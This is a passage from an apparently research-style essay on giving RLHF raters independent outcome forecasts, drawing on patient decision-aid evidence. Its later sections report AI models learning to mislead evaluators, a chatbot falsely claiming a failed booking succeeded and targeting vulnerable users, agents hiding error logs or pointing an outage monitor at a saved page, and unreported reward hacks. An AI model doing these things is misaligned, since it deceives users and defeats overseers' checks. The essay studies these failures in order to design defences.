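| Have prenatal screening | 2 | 0.99 (0.91 to 1.09) |
| Start a new diabetes medication | 4 | 1.65 (1.06 to 2.56) |

Some individual trials found bigger shifts. Among emergency patients with chest pain, 58% of those who used an aid had a cardiac stress test, compared with 77% of those who did not. In a small trial on atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes, 4 of 16 people with an aid started the blood thinner warfarin, compared with 15 of 16 whose care followed practice guidelines. For many other decisions, including birth control and treatment for high blood pressure, the aids made no difference.

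Later evidence has weakened the surgery result. The ratio was 0.79 in the 2014 edition of the Cochrane review and 0.86 in the 2017 edition, and Cheng and colleagues put it at 0.97 (0.90 to 1.04) across 42 trials. Their different mix of operations may explain part of the change. In their analysis, aids slightly increased preventive operations such as mastectomy (1.12) and may have reduced back surgery (0.70, interval 0.49 to 1.01). *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice* (2019) pooled 19 trials and found no significant effect on whether men were screened.

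Even a large and certain shift in how many patients choose a treatment wouldn't show that an aid had worked, because nobody knows the right number of knee replacements. Good information should lower the number of patients who have an operation if they expect too much of it, and raise the number who take a drug if they underrate it. It can also move people in opposite directions. In one trial of genetic testing in the 2017 edition, an aid made women at higher risk of breast cancer more inclined to have the test and women at average risk less inclined. The overall rate could stay the same while the tests went to the women with more reason to have them.

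Previews can have the same effect. Suppose raters compare the two website replies for 100 shops. The developer's standard favours moving tonight for the 50 shops that have a big sale on Monday, and waiting until Sunday for the other 50, which take orders around the clock. Without a preview, raters choose "move tonight" for 25 shops in each half. With one, they choose it for 40 of the sale shops and 10 of the others. The total is 50 both times, so a developer who counted only how often each reply was chosen would conclude that the preview had no effect. But the number of labels that meet the standard rises from 50 to 80, and the reward model can learn from this because its input includes the owner's question as well as the reply.

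A decision aid can also change treatment decisions without improving their quality, as a large trial from Denmark suggests. In *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement*, Pedersen, Lindberg-Larsen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 20 surgeons either to go through a booklet with patients who had severe hip or knee arthritis or to consult as usual. The analysis covered 581 patients. Surgeons scheduled an operation for 65% of patients in the booklet group and 87% in usual care. By the trial's definition, 43% of the booklet group and 44% of the usual care group made a good decision, which meant scoring above 60% on a short knowledge test and getting the treatment they preferred. Consultations with the booklet took 3.9 minutes longer.

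The booklet may not have caused the gap in surgery. Surgeons enrolled their own patients, which could have made the groups different from the start. The knee patients in the booklet group rated their health higher (a median of 65 out of 100, against 50). Six months later the gap in surgery had narrowed to 79% against 88%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Pedersen and colleagues call their findings inconclusive. They had no agreed threshold for a difference that would matter to patients, so they don't treat the similar scores as proof that the booklet was useless. Knowledge didn't differ either, with 58% of each group well informed. They suggest that Danish patients already know a good deal because they have usually seen a family doctor and a physiotherapist before they reach a surgeon. They also suggest that patients had no time to digest a booklet in the middle of a consultation.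 The evidence on timing is mixed. Cheng and colleagues found that aids raised knowledge when patients used them alone but not when a clinician delivered them, though only one trial tested delivery by a clinician. The 2017 Cochrane edition found similar gains either way.

Prior knowledge is the more useful explanation for someone designing a preview. A rater who has moved dozens of websites learns little from a table of outage counts, so a test on such raters could make a good preview look worthless.

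### Why regret barely moved

One might expect better-informed people to regret their decisions less. The standard questionnaire measures "distress or remorse" after a healthcare decision, according to the Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *Decision Regret Scale* page. In the version in PhenX Toolkit's *Regret about Healthcare Decisions*, people rate five statements about one past decision from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). The statements are that the decision was right, that they regret it, that they would make the same choice again, that it did them a lot of harm, and that it was wise.

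The scorer reverses the answers on regret and harm, so that 5 always means the most regret, and then averages the five answers on a scale from 0 to 100:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} 25\,(x_i - 1)$$

Here $x_i$ is the answer to statement $i$ after any reversal. Someone who mildly approves of their decision on every statement scores 25. *Relationship between decision regret, anxiety, and depression in surrogate decision-makers* (2026) counts any score above 25 as high, though researchers have not agreed on a cut-off.

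Moving one answer by one step changes the score by 5 points, so the average difference of 1.23 points in the Cochrane review is about a quarter of a step on one of the five statements. Even the most favourable end of the interval, 3.05 points, is less than one step.

One likely reason is that many people have little regret to begin with. In *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict*, the average score was 11.7 and 43% of patients scored zero. An aid that removed a quarter of the regret in such a group would lower the average by only 2.9 points, which is within the Cochrane interval. So the pooled result rules out a large drop in points but not a worthwhile proportional drop. Low initial regret can't be the whole explanation everywhere, though. *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret* (2025), a survey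 of 1,373 Canadians, found an average of 28.8, with half of respondents scoring above 25.

Averaging also dilutes the effect, because most people would have made the same choice without the aid, and most of them would have had the same result, good or bad. If an aid changes 10 choices in 100, and each change lowers that person's regret by 10 points, average regret falls by 1 point.

It is also hard to choose when to measure regret. The PhenX Toolkit recommends asking once people can reflect on the effects of the decision, which takes years for some decisions. *Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making* describes three trials of decision aids for young women facing fertility decisions after a cancer diagnosis. Researchers first measured regret after a month or six weeks, when few of the women could have known how their choice would turn out. Average regret scores then ranged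 from 14.2 to 24.4 with an aid and from 13.9 to 19.7 without one.

Measuring regret later brings a different problem, because people get used to their situation and find reasons to approve of what they did. If both groups do this, the difference between them shrinks. Trials that measure regret only once can't separate these explanations. In elective surgery, Cheng and colleagues found no clear effect on regret soon after the operation or at four to six months, and rated the certainty of this evidence as low or very low. *Assessing the Content and Effect of Web-Based Decision Aids* (2024), which covers breast reconstruction, also found no clear effect (−1.55 points, interval −6.00 to 2.90), but from only three trials.

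Jordan (2024) points out in *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare* that no trial in the 2024 review measured whether patients got the health outcomes they preferred. The medical evidence shows that aids produce better-informed decisions, but not that those decisions turn out better.

### Three different things called regret

The word "regret" also appears in research on AI training, where it has two other meanings. The shopping study by Liang and colleagues based its regret rate on product returns, and the rate was almost two-thirds lower with hindsight training. That reduction isn't comparable to the 1.23 points on a questionnaire, because the two numbers measure different things. The buyers also learned the result at once and could undo the purchase, which a patient can't do with an operation.

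In reinforcement learning, regret is a shortfall in reward. It compares what a system's actions are worth with what the best available actions would have been worth:

$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V^* - V(a_t)\big)$$

Here $V(a_t)$ is the expected reward of the action taken in case $t$, and $V^*$ is the expected reward of the best action. The total doesn't depend on how anyone feels about the decision. Because it uses expected rewards, choosing the best action adds nothing to the total, even if the outcome is bad.

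The website example shows how much the meanings can differ. Suppose that, by the developer's standard, a long outage is five times as bad as a late finish. In the simulated results from the first section, moving tonight has an expected loss of 0.08 × 5 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.45 per owner, and waiting until Sunday has an expected loss of 0.04 × 5 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.40. A system that always recommends moving tonight therefore has a regret of 0.05 per owner in the reinforcement-learning sense, and one that always recommends waiting has none.

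A questionnaire might favour the wrong reply. Among 100 owners who move tonight, at most 13 have a long outage or finish late, compared with as many as 24 among 100 who wait. More owners could therefore be unhappy with the advice to wait, even though it is better by the developer's standard, because late finishes are common and outages are rare. Whether an owner goes back to the old host would depend on how hard the second move was as well as on the quality of the advice.

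### How far raters resemble patients

Patients are the authority on how much pain or risk they will accept, but raters judge for strangers. The closest medical parallel is someone who decides for a relative, and the Cochrane review includes such people. For parents of newborns, *Parental involvement in neonatal decision-making* (2026) describes modest gains in knowledge and in how well choices match values, with little effect on whether parents consent. This suggests that people can use an aid on someone else's behalf. But parents care about the child and live with the result, while a rater may know only three sentences about the shop. If raters rely on personal taste where they lack information, the labels will mix many people's attitudes to risk. A preview therefore needs to state a standard for raters to apply, where a decision aid would use the patient's own values.

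An extra 1.5 minutes is easy to accept in one consultation, but it adds five hours over a rater's 200 comparisons. Practice may not reduce this time much. In the Danish trial, consultations with the booklet stayed longer than usual ones, with no clear change as surgeons saw more patients. Raters may well speed up more, since they don't have to hold a conversation each time. Misreading can also do more harm here than in a patient's single decision, because a rater who misreads the format may get every label wrong in the same direction.

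Decision aids are meant to supplement a conversation with a clinician, while raters often have nobody to ask. This difference may matter less for simple understanding, since patients learned from aids they used alone. It matters more when a case is unusual, because a clinician can notice that the figures in a leaflet don't apply to someone with a rare heart condition, but nobody does this for a rater unless the designer arranges it.

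The most serious difference is where the numbers come from. A good decision aid draws on studies of real patients, so people who learn its numbers learn something close to the truth. A preview may come from a model that has never been right about website moves. If it predicts 8 long outages in 100 and the true figure is 20, a rater who remembers the 8 would pass any test based on the preview and still badly underestimate the risk. Medical trials mostly didn't have to worry about this. With previews, the same success in teaching people the numbers could just as easily spread a forecaster's errors.

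### The goals that carry over

Three goals survive the comparison: raters should understand the preview, have accurate expectations and make judgments that fit the stated standard.

*Understanding* means that raters can correctly report what the preview shows. For the website move, they should know that waiting until Sunday leads to 4 fewer long outages in 100 and 15 more late finishes. The medical evidence is strongest for this goal, with a consistent result across more than 100 trials. How the numbers are worded and displayed will affect how many raters understand them.

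*Accurate expectations* means that what raters believe after seeing the preview is close to what happens. Designers have to check this against outcomes that the forecaster didn't produce, such as a hosting company's records of past moves. If the preview gives an 8 in 100 chance of a long outage but the records show 20 in 100 for similar shops, a rater who suspects the real figure is higher has a more accurate expectation than one who trusts the preview.

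*Judgments that fit the stated standard* take the place of choices that match a patient's values. A rater who accepts the website forecast should prefer waiting until Sunday if the standard counts a long outage as five times as bad as a late finish, but moving tonight if it counts the outage as only twice as bad. Designers should score this fit separately from understanding, because a combined score, like the one in most of the medical trials, could rise when raters learned the numbers even if their judgments fitted the standard no better. Time is best treated as a limit on how much a preview can contain, and regret has no clear counterpart for a rater who never learns what happened to the shop.

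A label can fit the standard and still disagree with the preview. If the forecast covered everything that mattered and the standard gave a weight to every outcome, a program could calculate which reply was better and the developer wouldn't need raters. Human raters are useful because forecasts leave things out. A rater who thinks of the shop's email, which the simulation ignored, and chooses the reply that protects it is applying the standard correctly, even if the other reply looks better in the table. A designer who counted that label as an error would be rewarding raters for copying the forecast.

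## Obtaining forecasts that the judged system cannot shape

A preview can give raters accurate expectations only if its forecaster is accurate, and training makes this harder to ensure. Training shifts the judged system towards replies that look good in the previews, including replies whose consequences the forecaster gets wrong. The judged system must therefore have no way of influencing the forecast.

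### Where a forecast can come from

A designer has five main sources to choose from. The ratings here are rough judgments, not measurements.

| Source | Accuracy | Cost per forecast | Independence from the judged system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of past cases | Good for common situations, poor for unusual ones | Low once someone has collected them | High |
| Sandbox run, which tries the advice on a copy | Good for whatever the copy includes | Moderate to high | High, unless the system can affect the tests |
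| Separate AI model | Unknown until someone checks it | Low to moderate | Depends on its input and training |
| The judged system itself | Unknown, with the same blind spots as the reply | Lowest | Low |
| Human forecasters | Good, given time and information | Highest | High if they don't read the reply |

Records are the best starting point where they exist. A hosting company can count how many small shops had a long outage after moving, and no reply written today can change that count. But records don't separate the effect of the advice from differences between the people who follow it and those who don't. Owners who make backups may be more careful in other ways, and that care would then explain some of Reply B's apparent advantage.

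A sandbox run fits the particular shop better. An engineer or a program copies the site to a spare server, tries the move and checks what breaks. This finds only the faults that someone tests for, and training can produce a system that passes the tests without doing the job. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found this with programming problems. Their evaluators typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. After training, evaluators approved its programs 14.3 percentage points more often, though the programs were barely more likely to be correct. Evaluators could run the code and had ten minutes for each program, but their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Similarly, if a sandbox checks only whether the shop's home page loads, training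 could favour advice that brings the home page up quickly but leaves the checkout broken.

If a hosting engineer needs five minutes per forecast, forecasting the consequences of both replies in 10,000 comparisons would take nearly 1,700 hours. Human forecasters are expensive at this scale, so engineers are more useful for checking a sample of a cheaper forecaster's work.

The judged system is the easiest forecaster to use because developers are already running it, and it did reasonably well in the simulated marketplace. But its forecasts tend to be wrong where its advice is wrong. A system that wrongly assumes the new host's transfer tool copies email will recommend the tool and also forecast that no email will be lost, so the rater gets no second opinion when one is most needed. For the website example, the best compromise is probably a separate model that starts from the hosting company's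 records and adjusts for the details of the shop.

### How good AI forecasters are

AI forecasters now predict public events about as well as the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had been ahead by 20.03 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion from a different benchmark. The choice of bot still matters a great deal, since a team of all 274 bots in Wilson's contest finished 12.08 points behind the professionals.

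These results are weak evidence of how well the same models would forecast the effects of one reply. Public events come with news coverage and often with other people's estimates. According to *The Copier Line*, 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price the benchmark gave them, and none demonstrably beat it. There is no market price for what happens if this shop moves tonight, and the owner's question may leave out much of what matters, such as where the shop keeps its email.

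A preview also has to estimate the difference between two replies accurately. Suppose the true chances of a long outage are 8% and 4%, and the forecaster's estimate for each reply is typically off by 3 percentage points (a standard deviation, with independent and roughly normal errors). The estimated difference is then typically off by about 4.2 points, more than the true difference of 4, and the forecaster ranks the two replies in the wrong order about one time in six. In practice, the errors for the two replies will often be similar and partly cancel. But nobody can check this cancellation directly, because the owner follows at most one of the replies and the outcome of the other is never observed.

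Finally, public events don't adapt to a bot's mistakes. Replies in training do.

### Checking the forecaster against records

A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events to which it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. To check this, a designer needs past cases that were not used to build the forecaster. The designer gives the forecaster only the information available before each move, then compares its forecasts with what happened. The invented results below cover 500 website moves.

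| Forecast chance of a long outage | Moves | Outages expected | Outages observed | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 4 | 5 | 2.5% |
| 5% | 150 | 7.5 | 12 | 8% |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 19 | 19% |
| 20% | 50 | 10 | 17 | 34% |

The forecaster predicts outages well for safe moves but badly underestimates the risk of dangerous ones. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the 10% row. If the true risk were 10%, the number of outages in 100 moves would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} = 3$, and 19 is three standard deviations above the expected 10. The 5% row is less clear, at about 1.7 standard deviations. A designer could correct the forecasts, for example by showing 19% where the model gives 10%, and then test the corrected version on fresh records.

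Calibration isn't enough by itself. Long outages followed 53 of the 500 moves, so a forecaster that gave every move a 10.6% chance would be perfectly calibrated on these records and no help at all in choosing between replies. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 for an outage, 0 for none), takes account of both problems. Lower is better. The constant forecast scores 0.095, the miscalibrated model 0.089 and the corrected model 0.085. (The last figure is flattering, because the correction uses the same records.)

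Designers should also check the forecasts for each kind of advice separately. Suppose the forecaster gives an 8% chance of a long outage to each of 100 same-night moves and 100 Sunday moves with a backup, and long outages follow 12 of the same-night moves and 4 of the Sunday ones. The overall rate is 16 in 200, which matches the 8% forecast, but the forecaster has missed the difference in risk between the two kinds of move, which the preview was supposed to show.

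Estimating the risk of a rare outcome takes many records. For a risk of about 8%, a standard error of one percentage point requires roughly 740 recorded moves.

### The independence condition

Good calibration on old records doesn't protect a forecaster from a misleading reply, because the old records contain no such replies. What does protect it is the condition behind the hindsight value that Liang and colleagues use: a reply may change the predicted outcome only by changing what the user does. In practice this means splitting the forecast into two steps:

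$$P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{reply}) = \sum_a P(a \mid \text{reply, user}) \; P(\text{outcome} \mid a, \text{facts})$$

Here $a$ is an action the user might take. The reply appears only in the first factor, which predicts the action. The second factor predicts the action's result.

Take the sentence from the first section, "this host's transfer tool has never failed". A forecaster that took it as fact cut its count of long outages for Reply A from 8 to 2. Now split the forecast. Suppose that half the owners who read the original Reply A make a backup anyway, and that a same-night move has a 5% risk of a long outage with a backup and 11% without. The average is 8%. If the reassuring sentence leads 90% of owners to skip the backup, the forecast becomes

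$$0.1 \times 5\% + 0.9 \times 11\% = 10.4\%$$

The same sentence now makes the preview worse. If the claim is false, this is the right result, because the sentence's only real effect is to make owners careless.

For text advice, a designer can meet the condition like this:

1. Collect the facts of the case from the owner's first message and from outside sources, before the judged system answers.
2. Have a model of the user read the reply and fill in a fixed form: when the owner moves, whether they make a backup, which tool they use and when they cancel the old contract.
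3. Give the forecaster the facts and the form, without the conversation.
4. Use the same forecaster and the same facts for both replies.

The form of a forecast matters because a free description can repeat claims from the system's reply. For example, "The owner moves tonight using the reliable transfer tool" repeats the claim that the tool is reliable. Later messages from the owner carry a similar risk, since by then the owner may be repeating what the system told them.

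This can make the forecast worse when the claim in the reply is true, because the forecaster lacks that information. The safest way to recover it is to check the claim independently and, if it holds up, add it to the facts for both replies. Leaving the reply in the prompt and telling the forecaster to distrust it may not be enough. EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind test in which plausible but wrong advice cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate on a set of agent tasks from 67.4% to 36.0%. A warning to look out for bad suggestions recovered only part of the loss. Those tasks weren't forecasts, but a forecaster reading a persuasive reply is in a similar position.

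### How independence fails even with a clean prompt

Keeping the conversation out of the prompt blocks only the most direct route from reply to forecast.

The judged system can also shape forecasts through shared weights, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. If the same model gives the advice and makes the forecasts, and developers keep updating it, training that rewards confident advice may also make its forecasts more optimistic. *Optimizing the Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* discusses a related effect, in which training pressure on a model's final answers also changes the reasoning it writes, and suggests shared weights as one possible mechanism. Using a frozen copy as the forecaster avoids this drift, but the copy still shares the blind spots the judged system had when developers copied it.

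A forecaster with its own weights can pick up the same bias from its training data. If developers fine-tune it on raters' approvals, perhaps to make its previews clearer, and raters like reassuring previews, the forecaster learns to write them. Developers should therefore train it only on recorded outcomes and improve the wording in a separate step that can't change the predicted numbers.

The reply can also influence the forecast through the simulated user, who has to take the reply seriously because real users do, but whose account must not determine the predicted outcome. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, the user asked for a booking and the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to give bad feedback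 when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had worked, to question whether the user should travel at all, or to carry on as if nothing had happened. A preview built by asking that simulated user how things went would have reported a successful booking. The outcome has to come from the booking system's records or, in the website example, from the forecaster's estimate of what happens to the site.

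### When training finds the forecaster's mistakes

Even a fully independent forecaster makes mistakes. Liang and colleagues are right that nothing the assistant writes can change those mistakes, but training can still teach the assistant to recommend actions whose results the forecaster predicts too favorably. Open-ended advice leaves much more room for this than the marketplace, where customers could only buy one of three products or leave.

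A third reply, C, tells the owner to move tonight and cancel the old hosting contract immediately. Many shops keep their email with the old host, and cancelling deletes it. The forecaster's records cover websites but not email, so its preview shows the money saved and no additional harm. Suppose that 5% of the system's replies are like C at the start of training, and that the forecaster is right about the other 95%. Suppose also that 30 in 100 owners who follow C's advice lose their email, and that 69 in 100 raters prefer C to sound advice because of the preview.

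This split multiplies the odds that the system writes C by $e^{0.8/\tau}$, according to the formulas in the first section. A smaller $\tau$ lets the system move further from its starting point.

| Stage | Replies like C | Owners who lose email, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 1.5 |
| After training, $\tau = 0.5$ | 20.7% | 6.2 |
| After training, $\tau = 0.2$ | 74.2% | 22.3 |
| After training, $\tau = 0.1$ | 99.4% | 29.8 |

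The forecaster is the same in every row. A check before training would have found it right 95% of the time, but at $\tau = 0.1$ it is wrong about nearly every reply the system writes. Underrating another 5% of replies by the same amount would not balance this out, because training would make those replies rarer, and errors that cancelled on average before training would no longer cancel.

This calculation assumes that the system can give the faulty advice to everyone. Some forecasting errors affect only certain users. If the forecaster were wrong only about shops that use an unusual payment system, and those shops asked 5% of the questions, training couldn't increase that share, but it could teach the system to recognise the shops and give them worse advice. Williams and colleagues found this kind of behaviour when they made only 2% of simulated users vulnerable to manipulation. The chatbot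 learned to identify those users from cues in their background and encouraged harmful behaviour when talking to them. It behaved properly with nearly everyone else, so average results can look fine in such cases.

Another of their settings resembles training against a faulty forecaster. Simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the simulation gave those who tried it a good experience, which raised their later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers and made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues rightly call this setup unrealistic, but a preview that covered only the first week would also make smoking look harmless.

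The main defence is to keep checking forecasts during training, using replies from the current system and looking most closely at those with the most favourable previews. A second forecaster that developers never use for training can help. If replies keep improving according to the training forecaster but not the second one, training has probably started to exploit errors. But two forecasters built from the same website records would both miss the email problem. Calling real owners would find it. With 22.3 in 100 owners losing email, calls to 20 owners would find at least one case about 99 times in 100. Before training, with 1.5 in 100 affected, 20 calls would find one only about a quarter of the time, so a single audit before training is a poor substitute for later ones.

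### Raters who see only part of the picture

A preview is one of several windows through which raters see the results of a system's work, and research on partial views explains what training does with the gaps. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse a rater who sees only some of what happened and fills in the rest from their own beliefs. Let $G(s)$ be the true value of a sequence of events $s$, and $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$ the value that the rater would expect after seeing the visible part. The rater's two possible errors are

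$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)) \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\, G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

$E^+$ is overestimation and $E^-$ is underestimation. Ordinary RLHF rewards the system for $G_{\text{obs}}$. Lang and colleagues prove that if a system looks best but is not actually optimal, it must show *deceptive inflation*, *overjustification* or both, compared with an optimal system. Deceptive inflation means looking better by increasing average overestimation. Overjustification means reducing underestimation while lowering true value. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees.

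Their main example is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages, and the same reasoning applies to an agent that moves the shop's website. Suppose a failed move is worth −2 if the log shows the errors, −3 if the agent hides them (because nobody knows to fix anything), and 0 if the agent never tried. A rater who finds nothing in the log about the move has to guess whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. If the rater gives a hidden failure probability $p$, they value an empty log at $-3p$. Hiding the errors earns a better rating than showing them whenever $-3p > -2$, or $p < 2/3$, and few raters are suspicious enough to put $p$ at two-thirds or higher.

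Overjustification is easier to miss because it looks like diligence. In another example, the agent fills the log with detail that the reader doesn't want, just to prove that it did the work. With previews, the system might advise the owner to spend an evening on precautions that do little except improve the displayed counts.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the underlying logic as an inequality. Let $J$ be a system's true value and $\Delta$ the amount by which the evaluation overstates it. If a worse system $\pi'$ looks at least as good as the best system $\pi^*$, then

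$$\Delta(\pi') - \Delta(\pi^*) \ge J(\pi^*) - J(\pi')$$

To score as well as the better system, the worse one needs an evaluation error in its favour at least as large as its real disadvantage, which can be very small. When a long outage counts as five late finishes, always moving tonight is worse than always waiting by 0.05 per owner. A forecaster that consistently misses one long outage per 100 runs for Reply A closes that gap (0.01 × 5 = 0.05). Unlike this consistent error, the random error from having only 100 simulated runs averages out over thousands of comparisons, although it is larger for any one question.

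Lang and colleagues note that the problem would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly about the results. An accurate preview brings raters closer to that ideal. Their analysis leaves out cases where the system itself tells people the results of its actions. Their example is an AI that manages someone's savings and assures them that the savings are growing. If the judged system wrote the preview, raters would be relying on its own account in the same way.

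Early experimental evidence supported this. In the other half of their study, Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. Training on ratings raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 41.0% to 65.1%, but barely changed the model's accuracy. The model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The models were small, and the evaluators could have found the truth in the passage with enough time to read it all.

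In more recent work, Li and colleagues train a monitor alongside the agent. The monitor reads everything the agent did and describes any deception it finds. A separate verifier then checks the claim and penalises the agent if the claim is confirmed. The monitor scores $c$ points for a correct accusation and 0 for a correct report of no deception, and any other report loses it $c$. If the verifier's average score is never off by more than $\varepsilon$, an honest report on an innocent agent scores at least $-\varepsilon$, and a false accusation scores at most $-c + \varepsilon$. Honesty therefore scores higher as long as $\varepsilon < c/2$, so the verifier can be quite unreliable. The agent's penalty must also exceed what it gains by deceiving. In tests with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method beat the strongest alternative by 26.0% at reducing deception in a role-playing task,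 and the gains persisted when the monitor was much weaker than the agent.

That helps most with agents, because it needs a record of what the agent did. With advice, there is no such record until the owner acts. Training can also make bad behaviour harder to see. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run that put pressure on a model's visible reasoning. During that run, the share of the model's reward hacks that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

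### The tampered camera

Even a perfectly accurate forecast can mislead if it predicts the wrong thing. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano and colleagues, illustrates this with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People choose between its plans with the help of a model that predicts what the vault's camera will show. One plan lets a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The model correctly predicts footage of a diamond, so people approve the plan.

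A better predictor doesn't help, because the model already predicted the footage correctly. Developers could instead train the model to answer whether the diamond is still there, using cases in which they know the answer. But the model could learn to report either what its own prediction implies about the diamond or what a person watching the footage would conclude. These answers match in every case that people can label correctly, and differ only when someone has fooled the camera, which makes the labels wrong too. In 2024, Lang and colleagues still described eliciting a model's own knowledge as an unsolved problem.

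Suppose an agent running an online store can change the program that checks the site for outages. If it points that program at a saved copy of the home page, a preview that forecasts the number of alerts will correctly show zero, even if the site is down. The preview should forecast something closer to what the owner cares about, such as completed orders, and a payment company's records are better evidence of those than the agent's own log. A system that only gives advice poses less of this risk because it usually has no access to the tools that measure the outcome. With an agent, the designer has to work out which measurements it could alter and leave those out of the preview. Adding more measurements doesn't help if the agent can alter them all.

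## Choosing which outcomes and cases to show

An accurate forecast from an independent forecaster can still steer raters by leaving something out. In the website example, a preview that shows only long outages (8 in 100 with Reply A, 4 in 100 with Reply B) favours waiting until Sunday. A preview that shows only how many moves finish by Monday (95 in 100 with Reply A, 80 in 100 with Reply B) favours moving tonight.

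Suppose again that the developer's standard counts a long outage as five times as bad as a late finish. The expected losses per owner, measured in late finishes, are then:

| What the preview shows | Reply A | Reply B | Apparent advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outages only | 0.40 | 0.20 | B by 0.20 |
| Completion dates only | 0.05 | 0.20 | A by 0.15 |
| Both | 0.45 | 0.40 | B by 0.05 |

The outage preview happens to favour the right reply, B, but it makes B's advantage look four times as large as it is. It would also favour B for a shop where an outage is only twice as bad as a late finish, even though A is the better reply for that shop.

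Raters probably won't correct for the gap themselves. According to *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids* (Abhyankar, Volk and colleagues, 2013), people ignore missing information by default and so may overvalue or undervalue an option. Medicine offers some evidence that omissions affect choices. Stacey and Volk (2021), in *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration*, recall that patients had fewer hysterectomies and fewer operations for herniated discs when they knew about the non-surgical options. Yet Gheondea-Eladi (2019), in *Patient decision aids*, found that 12 of 20 aids drawn at random from an IPDAS list left some branches of the decision undiscussed.

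### The IPDAS rules and the evidence behind them

The current standards, version 5.0, appeared in June 2026. Voters from 26 countries, 202 in all, took part in the update (Volk, Lewis and colleagues, 2026, *Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)*). The standards contain seven qualifying criteria, which a tool must meet to count as a decision aid, ten essential criteria meant to reduce biased decisions, and 54 enhancing criteria that may improve quality. A change needed 66% support in each of four groups of voters (Stacey, Volk and colleagues, 2025, *International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)*). A criterion's rank therefore reflects how widely people agree on it, and the evidence behind the criteria is uneven.

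| Rule | Rank | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| List the options, including "wait and see" where relevant | Qualifying | Fewer operations once patients knew the alternatives |
| Describe the benefits and harms of the options | Qualifying | Theory about how people treat missing information |
| Present them in a balanced manner | Essential | A few experiments on bias, many user ratings |
| Let people compare options side by side | Enhancing | User ratings |
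| Use one time frame for all options and outcomes | Enhancing | Expert advice |
| Describe what happens if the patient chooses no treatment | Enhancing | The ethics of informed consent |

Balance is the hardest of these to test. *Providing Balanced Information about Options in Patient Decision Aids* (Martin, Andersen and colleagues, 2021) essentially defines a balanced aid as one that covers all the relevant options completely and objectively without favouring any of them. Of the 64 articles it reviewed, 42 measured balance and only 8 examined mechanisms that might introduce bias.

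User ratings are weak evidence, including for side-by-side displays. Abhyankar and colleagues found ten studies that asked people whether an aid was balanced. Between about 70% and 96% of people said yes in the six studies whose aids had a side-by-side display, compared with between 16% and 57% in the other four. But the aids dealt with different decisions, and the ratings measure only how balanced the aid seemed. A preview that showed outages side by side but left out completion dates might still be rated highly.

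People also disagree about whether an aid should always be neutral. Some argue that it may lean against a bias patients already have, so that they end up with a balanced view. Abhyankar and colleagues suggest dealing with misconceptions in a separate part of the aid, which seems right for previews too. If raters are known to overrate decisive-sounding advice, the instructions can warn them about it. Tilting the forecast against such advice would make every label depend on the designer's guess about the size of the bias.

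### Drawing up the list

A designer can start by listing what could go well or badly under each reply, then merge the two lists and forecast every item for both replies. Otherwise, a problem listed under only one reply looks like one the other doesn't have. If there is no forecast for an important item, the preview should still name it ("Email: not forecast"), because raters may not notice that it is missing.

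The items should also mean something to the person who has to live with them. In *Beyond Fracture Probability*, Nguyen (2026) criticises the calculators that doctors use to estimate a patient's risk of breaking a bone. They might give a 15% chance of a fracture without mentioning that within a year of a hip fracture, about a fifth of people die and more than half don't regain their earlier mobility. They also leave out how much treatment would lower the risk. Nguyen uses this argument to promote a tool called BONEcheck, but the criticism is valid regardless of the tool's merits. "Long outage" similarly leaves out consequences that a rater who has never run a shop may not know. A line underneath could explain that customers can't place orders while the site is down.

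That line belongs under the outage count. If "long outage", "lost orders" and "customer complaints" each had its own row, one event would appear three times, and a rater who counted rows would give it too much weight.

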